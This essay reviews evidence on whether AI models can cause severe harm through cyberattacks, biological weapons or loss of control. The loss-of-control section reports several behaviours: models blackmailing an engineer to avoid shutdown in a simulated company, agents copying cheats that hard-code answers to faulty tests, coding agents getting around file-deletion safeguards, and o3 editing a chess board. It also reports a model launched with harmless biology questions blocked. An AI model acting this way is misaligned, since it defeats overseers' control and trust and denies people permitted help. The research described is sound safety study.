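For safety, it may matter more that neither of them thought the plan worth the effort. Carlini and colleagues argue that defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious may become much weaker when a model can do the tedious parts quickly. They expect defences that block an attack outright to hold up better. Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an outsider could trigger, but after several thousand scans it couldn't turn any into a successful remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. It took full control only when it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine.

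### How big a jump it was

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes someone who found the announcement "overhyped" and wanted to know what role humans had played. But Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, also argues that AI can cause harm without being AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a match for people at most tasks). He in effect rejects premise 2 while remaining sceptical about the models.

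The fullest outside review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months). Someone extending the trend line would have expected a model this good in about November, but it arrived in April. This is a problem for premise 3, that people can know in advance what a model will be able to do.

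Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found as many with the same money. A startup called AISLE said even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. In the code library curl, which several AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

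This is a reasonable objection to Anthropic's marketing, but it doesn't support the reassuring argument. If weaker models could already find serious flaws in widely used software, this part of an attack requires less ability than the April results suggested.

### Attacking a whole network

An attacker can test an exploit on their own copy of a program, where failures have few consequences and alert nobody. But breaking into a company's network takes many steps across many computers, and mistakes may set off an alarm.

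The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulates such attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

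The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed a simulation called Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. Epoch AI notes that the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners completed that one too in 3 of 10 attempts.

By December, AISI had built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public versions would be harder to use this way. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on AISI's harder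 networks, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that the models' progress changes the risks for every organisation.

Safeguards may not restrict these abilities for long. AISI also found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

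Defenders can send out software updates, but people take time to install them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn newly announced flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. An organisation that used to have a few weeks to install an update might now have less than a day. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as defenders did from earlier tools for finding flaws, but expect the transition to be difficult.

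### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* describes an operation that began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and malicious software to compromise two engineers' computers, then used a third engineer's computer to take the money.

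Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the only new element was the attackers' use of one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Everything else was a standard method, such as a fake recruiter or a reused password, and he said none of it "required a model."

The theft is strong evidence that old methods can cause enormous losses, which is what a critic of premise 2 needs. It is weaker evidence that AI makes such losses more likely, because Segal thinks the thieves could have done nearly all of it without AI, though they may still have used AI to save labour. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive their targets. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also says that AI is helping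 attackers, and put the number of cryptocurrency hacks at three or four a day, according to Ingham (2026), in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*.

Neither claim shows how much AI contributed to this theft. But the attackers spent months targeting a few employees, and a group with a capable model could try the same approach on hundreds of people at once.

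## Biological weapons: known threats and new ones

Breaking into a network takes little besides a computer, but making a biological weapon also takes materials, a laboratory and practical skill. It is therefore less obvious that recombining published knowledge is enough to cause severe harm with biological weapons. AI companies have had to take a position on this because their safety policies specify which abilities require extra safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both set one threshold for help with known weapons and another for help with new ones.

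### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ability counts as High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and as Critical if it could plausibly open up a new kind of severe threat "with no ready precedent".

| | High | Critical |
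|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to make known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a high-level goal |
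| What OpenAI must do | Put strong safeguards in place before release | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

The High threshold for biology would make little sense if severe harm required more than learned procedures, as premise 2 claims. The threshold concerns helping novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create threats that experts already know how to make. A model could therefore reach it without any new ideas.

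OpenAI reasons the same way when it decides which abilities to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't already cause it with older tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An old weapon therefore meets this criterion if someone who couldn't have made it before now can.

The Critical threshold also depends less on invention than its description suggests. A model connected to laboratory equipment would reach the biological threshold by making a known regulated agent from start to finish on its own. A model could reach the cybersecurity threshold by using familiar techniques on previously undiscovered flaws. So a model under the composition limit, which can chain learned procedures but can't invent one, could in principle cross either threshold. OpenAI still has reasons to worry more about new threats. It calls new cyberattacks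 unpredictable, and it expects society to have few defences against a new agent as severe as the worst on the US government's list.

In June 2025, OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" level in biology. In *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*, Nolan (2025) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said AI was not yet creating completely unknown biological threats. "We are more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with," he said. He also thought that a testing system that was right 99% of the time would be nowhere near good enough.

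AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold doesn't specify whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with basic training, that is the difference between 100 potential weapon-makers and a million.

### The policies in force in late 2026

OpenAI has kept its wording. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. High and Critical become Tier 2 and Tier 3 there, with almost the same definitions. The new document sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework is still the foundation of its approach.

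OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that in August the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for computer attacks, about sixteen months after it wrote the threshold down. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also separates known from new weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could be catastrophic. The threshold for new weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce human expertise. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading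 universities could use the model to develop and use a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to track the danger better. The revised threshold defines novelty in a way that a model can satisfy without surpassing people. A model under the human-ability limit, which can't gain kinds of ability that the writers of its training text lacked, could still do what a few hundred people can do. The danger is that anyone with the money and a copy of the model could use their expertise.

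Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by the scale of the harm, not by whether the weapon is new. A model reaches the upper level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at a severe scale. A lower level, added in April, covers attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. The April edition was still the newest in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the company's October model against both levels.

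| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices can make known threats | Experts can develop a new threat, or the system makes a threat by itself | Tools available in 2021 (lower threshold) |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training can make known weapons | A well-funded team can develop new weapons without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 (higher threshold) |
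| Google | Attacks could do significant harm | Attacks could do severe harm | No generative AI |

If a company compared each model only with the one before it, many small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any model crossing a threshold. All three companies avoid this by comparing with a fixed point. But Google also considers what other companies have released when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk.

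The best models may already be able to help people make known biological weapons, and their developers can't rule it out. Anthropic added stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg asked whether the tests behind such decisions show what an amateur could do with a model's help. A company that doesn't know must either assume its model is dangerous or risk releasing it with too little protection.

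The evidence on new weapons is thinner. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of that threshold. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), agreed, based on the public evidence, but criticised how Anthropic reached this conclusion. Anthropic relied mainly on experts who tried to use the model and found its strategic advice and ideas inadequate. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three assessed its help with chemical weapons. On an automated RNA design test, the reviewers estimated that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic also reported no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. Premise 3, that people can know in advance what a model can do, depends here on the opinions of a few specialists.

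### Skill that nobody writes down

Sceptics have their best argument in biology, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that can't easily be put into words. A cook can read that bread dough should be kneaded until it feels right, but has to learn from experience what that feels like. Similarly, experienced biologists notice when cells look unhealthy or know which step of a procedure they can rush, and they usually learned this in person from someone else.

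A model that learns from text can't retrieve a skill that nobody has written down, or combine it with anything. It may therefore lack the same skills a novice lacks. Some developers try to widen this gap in the model's knowledge by filtering biological text out of the training data.

In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having plenty of money and members with scientific training. Its failure shows that money and textbooks aren't always enough, but it doesn't prove that missing skill was the obstacle, because the cult made other mistakes as well.

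The argument has two weaknesses. First, plenty of practical know-how is written down, in theses, product manuals and online discussions where people ask why an experiment went wrong. No single person could read all of this, but a model can learn from a large part of it. Second, a novice can describe a failure to a model, or send a photograph, and ask for the likely cause.

Companies have therefore started testing practical knowledge directly. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists several such tests, including an unpublished one on tacit knowledge and another based on real laboratory errors. The best-known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025. It has 322 questions about what went wrong in virology experiments, many with images. Practising virologists wrote the questions, aiming for ones a web search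 wouldn't answer.

Virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and only answered questions in their own specialities. The low score partly reflects the format, since they had to pick every correct statement from a list and got no partial credit. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists.

This is a serious problem for the claim that models lack practical knowledge. Either much of what virologists consider unwritten has been written down, or models can infer it from what has. But choosing the right diagnosis from a list is easier than noticing the problem in the lab, and noticing it is easier than fixing it. To find out whether the knowledge helps, researchers have to give it to people and observe their lab work.

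### What happens when novices get a model

In an early experiment in January 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of 10. With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only about 25 people per condition in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. It also tested written answers, not laboratory work.

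In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from early 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had used only the internet on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

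In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks chosen to resemble a workflow for producing a virus. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

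About 5.2% of those with models (four people) completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without (five people). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In a task on growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models did better in four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical one by about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

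The result is the strongest evidence for the sceptics, because models that helped novices beat experts on computer-based tasks made little measurable difference in the lab. But the trial was too small to rule out a dangerous effect. Doubling the number of people who can do something dangerous would matter a great deal, yet if models had doubled the completion rate here, about ten people would have finished instead of five, and a study with 153 participants would usually fail to detect that difference.

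The trial also tested novices using models from mid-2025, and both the novices and the models can change. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them, which suggests that the novices could have gotten more out of the models. A newer model that asks better questions or prompts the user to check a step might close some of this gap, even if it had no more biological knowledge.

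These trials provide little evidence about people who already have the skill. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) listed biological misuse among the activity the company had disrupted since the previous December. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026), the blocked users were scientists whose work "could support" weapons development. Governments also employ such people, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes. A lack of tacit knowledge is an obstacle for a novice, but a trained biologist has that knowledge and may lack only the idea or the time. Partly for this reason, Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology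 questions blocked, including harmless ones.

### New proteins from known methods

The second threshold matters more for trained users, because they could act on a new design if a model gave them one. The most relevant evidence comes from proteins, which are chains of amino acids. There are 20 common amino acids, and their order in the chain largely determines the shape it folds into and what it will stick to. A chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible orders, or about 10¹³⁰. Only a minute fraction of these have occurred in nature, so designers have many new ones to try.

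In November 2026, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI described how its general-purpose models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models trained on protein data usually do this work. In laboratory tests, designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed signs of binding to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a *Nature* report. However, specialised models supplied some of the sequences and helped choose which candidates to test.

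If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of 20 binds is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. An 11% success rate is therefore high enough to be useful to a laboratory that can test a few dozen designs.

The designs are new, but the procedures used to make them are mostly familiar. Researchers have designed binding proteins for years, and the specialised models that helped are established tools. The result is consistent with the composition limit, which allows known methods to produce new designs.

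A system may be able to produce a "novel threat" without inventing a new method, so evidence that a model only recombines known procedures would not show that it is below OpenAI's Critical threshold or Anthropic's threshold for new weapons.

But the protein results are a long way from a new weapon. Binding is a single property that a laboratory can measure directly, and scientists can learn from public databases full of examples. A new biological threat would need many properties at once, and these would have to hold inside a living body, amid thousands of other processes. As an illustration, if a design needed just five properties and had an independent 11% chance of each, about one design in 62,000 would have them all. The real odds could be better or much worse, and nobody can work them out from a binding test. Data on how whole organisms behave is also far scarcer than data on single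 proteins.

OpenAI's results are also useful for designing medicines, many of which work by binding to a target. A medicine also needs several properties at once, and most candidates fail at a later stage than binding.

### Slow checks

Richard Sutton describes discovery as producing candidates, testing them and keeping the best. On this account, biology should lag behind software because testing takes longer. A language model can produce candidates equally quickly in either field, but it can test a program in a second, so checking a thousand takes about 17 minutes. If a biological experiment takes three weeks and a laboratory can run ten at once, checking a thousand candidates takes almost six years.

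Some biological tests, such as binding tests, are much quicker than this. But OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out that "biology is physical" and that useful progress depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. A weapon-maker would also have to hide all of these, and would have no harmless way to find out whether a weapon would spread among people.

Biological checks are also harder to interpret, especially for people who lack tacit knowledge. When a program fails a reliable test, something is wrong with the program, but an experiment can fail because the idea was wrong or because the person made a mistake. Suppose that an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and that a right idea always works if someone carries it out properly. A skilled biologist who carries out experiments properly 95% of the time can conclude from a failure that the idea has only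 about a 5% chance of being right. A novice who carries them out properly 20% of the time should still think it has a 44% chance, so three weeks of work has barely changed the novice's estimate.

So a model that proposes excellent candidates may still be of limited use to an unskilled person, because neither of them can tell which candidates are excellent. This is a better reason for reassurance than the claim that models can't have new ideas, and it would hold even for a model that wasn't limited to its training data. But it depends on the present state of laboratories, which can change. Robots can carry out procedures more consistently than a novice, and companies already use computer models to predict the results of some experiments, as the specialised models did when they picked out proteins worth testing. OpenAI's Critical threshold allows for this by covering a model connected to equipment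 that does the whole job.

Slow checking also hurts defenders, in one way more than attackers, because vaccine makers have to test carefully in people that a vaccine is safe as well as effective. Defenders usually can't send out a fix overnight, as a software company can, so defences that don't depend on identifying the threat are more valuable. Filtered air and a good mask, for example, should work about as well against a new airborne disease as against an old one. OpenAI's biodefence plan includes better respiratory protection and cleaner air, along with screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

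## Whether an AI could deceive or resist people with strategies found in text

When someone uses a model to attack a network or make a weapon, that person supplies the aim. In a loss of control, no person supplies the aim, and the system would probably have to mislead or resist the people in charge of it. Premise 2, that severe harm needs more than learned procedures, looks most plausible in this case. Some sceptics go further and argue that a system that can only imitate has no aim of its own.

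### What a dangerous machine would need

In 2024, Chollet told Carroll that intelligence is just a pathfinding ability. It turns past experience into ways of reaching a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal, much as a navigation app finds routes without wanting to go anywhere. He said that anyone who wanted to build something like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, would have to add several things on purpose:

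- the ability to perceive the world and act in it with no human in between
- values of its own
- the ability to set its own goals without supervision

He thought this sounded like a bad idea that people had little reason to try.

Developers have since built agents that read files and web pages and act on what they find, often with nobody approving each step, because such agents are useful. Agents also choose some of their own goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that decides to download a software library while solving a coding problem. The download is a small step towards the user's goal, but almost any goal also gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal afterwards.

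Chollet also said that a machine with all these additions would start to be dangerous "even before you add intelligence". So his reassurance depends on nobody building such a machine, and a limit on what it could invent adds little reassurance.

A model may not need values of its own to deceive or resist people, either. Human writing is full of lying, blackmail and sabotage, as well as stories about machines that rebel. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute and doubt much of the evidence on this subject, still think it reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalise human schemes for deceiving people or gaining power. They add that safety training may only partly suppress this. A model could then write a blackmail letter because similar stories usually continue that way, and it would make little difference to the recipient whether the model wanted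 anything.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 leading models in simulated companies. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down, with senior management's approval, and that he is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object to it or threaten to expose the affair.

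Many models chose blackmail. Fortune (2025) reported rates of 96%, 80% and 79% for some leading models, and models from different companies behaved similarly. In one transcript, the model acknowledged that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but treated it as the most effective way to keep serving American interests.

Anthropic wasn't sure at first where this behaviour came from. One possibility was that its own reinforcement learning had accidentally rewarded something similar. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that it came mainly from pre-training. On their account, the company's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so it hadn't taught the model how to behave as an agent with tools. The model treated Kyle's emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI tend to go.

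Some of their evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a related scenario that tempts the model to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. This suggests that the safety training had shaped a particular character, and that the model returned to behaviour it had learned earlier when it played a different one. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, describes repeating part of the later training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour should have risen if that training was the cause, but it fell slightly and then levelled off.

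The Next Web (2026) calls this perhaps the simplest explanation, since the test matched a pattern in the training text and the model continued it. That makes the episode less eerie, but it counts against premise 2. Blackmail is an old strategy, so a model could attempt it even under the retrieval limit, which allows a model only to reproduce or blend close matches to what it has seen.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who can write many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. Anthropic's researchers once wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by giving that goal as making paperclips. An AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and it is very hard to see how anything in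 Claude's later training could have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

If this picture is right, it is somewhat reassuring. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to have causes that people recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. People also have long experience with dishonest insiders, which is why many companies require two signatures on a large payment. If an AI knew only the tricks described in books, people defending against it could learn the same tricks from those books.

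People still fall for old tricks, and an AI could try them on many people at once. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the assistant character explains all of a model's behavior. Some people suspect that the underlying model has purposes of its own and plays the assistant only when that serves them. If so, studying the character would not reveal the danger.

### Do stories about bad AI make models worse?

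If models learn how to behave from stories about AI, changing the stories should change the behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, about 1% of the training text consisted of artificial documents, such as news articles and plot summaries, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

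Each model then answered thousands of questions with two options. In one, the model imagines that it is designing its successor and chooses whether to make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training text | Questions that the artificial documents addressed | Questions they did not address |
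|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers. But training on extra stories about bad AIs did little more than move the model from choosing the bad option slightly less than half the time to choosing it half the time, as random guessing would. Its extra misbehaviour didn't carry over to questions that the documents hadn't addressed. After the usual later training, it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. The harm lasted, however, when the researchers added the bad documents near the end of pre-training.

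The good documents had a much larger effect. After further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two options is much simpler than acting as an agent, and that their models are far less capable than the best ones.

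Kutasov and colleagues tried a similar remedy on larger models, training them on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, because the training could have reduced it whatever the cause. The filtering experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause, but only for small models.

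Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted temptations similar to those in the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI also explained its values in the transcripts, misbehaviour fell to 3%. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, though the company says its checks can't rule out other situations in which a model would take catastrophic action.

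*Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests that deleting every story about a rogue AI wouldn't be enough to keep a model from learning bad behaviour, because models can also pick it up from stories about people. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes rude and the adviser, still friendly, starts to give subtly harmful advice. In ordinary conversations on new topics, the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice 16% of the time when the user was rude and never when the user stayed polite. It advised one user, who insulted it while asking about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, to bypass the breaker, which is there to prevent fires.

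A model fine-tuned only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time, so the 100 stories made a large difference. But those stories were 1.7% of a small, uniform collection, while ordinary training text has forgiving characters as well as vengeful ones. The researchers also found that the assistant was more likely to copy characters who resembled it. When helpful characters had a habit of talking about bees and dismissive ones had a habit of talking about crows, the assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. If the same is true of ordinary training, a story about a courteous secretary who quietly takes revenge might influence a model more than a story about the Terminator.

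### The objection that researchers staged the evidence

Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Many scientists thought a breakthrough was close. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, counted what it signed, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right answers. Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive 16-sign demand for an orange.

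They see similar mistakes in work on AI scheming, which they define as pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. Some of the evidence is anecdotal. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 pretended to be a blind person so that a worker hired online would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested the hiring website and done the browsing for the model, and outsiders don't know what other hints it received.

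Other studies lack a proper comparison. In a study of whether models hide their abilities, researchers told the models to give wrong answers and found that they did, which may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing how a model wavers between finishing a task and shutting down with how it handles two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers in the same way over dessert, its wavering over shutdown may not reveal any urge to survive.

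They also object that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways for the model to meet its goal and put strong pressure on it. They liken a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly and still be unlikely to betray anyone offstage. The criticism gets some support from a member of Anthropic's alignment team, whom Willison (2026) quotes as saying that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", policymakers in particular.

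The objection is convincing about frequency. We can infer almost nothing about how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office from a 96% rate in a scenario that researchers built to produce blackmail. The objection is less convincing against the claim that models can carry out such a plan, which is what matters for premise 2. The comparison with an actor is also weaker than it looks, because an actor's gun is a prop, while a model connected to a real mailbox could send a real person the same threatening email it wrote in the test.

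Evidence from outside the laboratory can help answer the objection. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected more than 183,000 transcripts of AI behaviour that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They identified 698 incidents related to scheming, none of them catastrophic. In some, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important work. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so increased interest in the subject probably doesn't explain all of the growth.

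The 698 incidents still don't show how often such behaviour occurs, because people post the conversations that surprise them and the researchers used search terms to find the posts. The researchers also counted behaviour that was either covert or against the user's wishes, although their definition of scheming requires both. For example, an agent that openly deletes files may just be careless.

*SchemeArena* (2026) improves on earlier experiments by changing one feature of a scenario at a time, and by testing separately whether agents scheme unprompted and whether they can scheme when given guidance. Another language model simulates the agents' tools, so the scenarios are still staged, but the comparisons should show which features of the staging affect whether agents scheme.

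### Agents that copy a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) has more of the controls that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents and registered each experiment's design and predictions beforehand.

The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. For example, if the task is to double a number and the faulty test expects 3 to give 7, an agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 7 whenever the input is 3. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly.

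Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, but the pattern held for the other OpenAI models and two open ones. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

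Vaid considers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the record may show agents a method that works. There is evidence for both. Telling lone agents in one sentence that programs are accepted if they pass the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, even though they had seen no example of cheating. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who then saw one still cheated, which is hard to explain if they were treating the label as permission.

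Neither explanation requires the agents to want anything, and any programmer would recognise the trick. It is a good example of a model doing something forbidden without inventing anything. A model can also learn a method from its teammates after training, so a list of what was in its training data wouldn't be enough to predict what a group of copies will do. A company that tested this model on its own would have seen little cheating.

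The cheating could also spread from one agent. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings were much less effective once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted.

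The cheating habit faded quickly, which gives sceptics some support. On a second problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first, compared with 32% among those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. To resist human control for months, an AI would need to keep its aims through many such breaks, and these agents mostly dropped theirs.

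Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in ordinary work.

### Tricks that no text contains

A model can learn to deceive from text because people have written about deception. Reinforcement learning can also reward a trick that nobody has written about, if the model happens to try it and the score goes up. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 20% of attempts, and once in a thousand attempts tries a trick that always fools the test. If each round of training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, the odds of using the trick rise fivefold per round. After five rounds, the model would use it in about three quarters of its attempts, if its honest success rate stayed the same.

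The training-data limit covers only strategies learned from text. If a model's training tasks reward cheating, it can learn to cheat through its own attempts instead. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their stories and documents would prevent this, so someone would have to fix the tasks.

It can be hard to tell whether a model learned a given behaviour from human writing or from training on tasks. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which o3, playing chess against a much stronger program, tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Cheating at games is a common theme in human writing, but a model trained on thousands of computer tasks might also have learned that editing a file is sometimes the quickest way to win.

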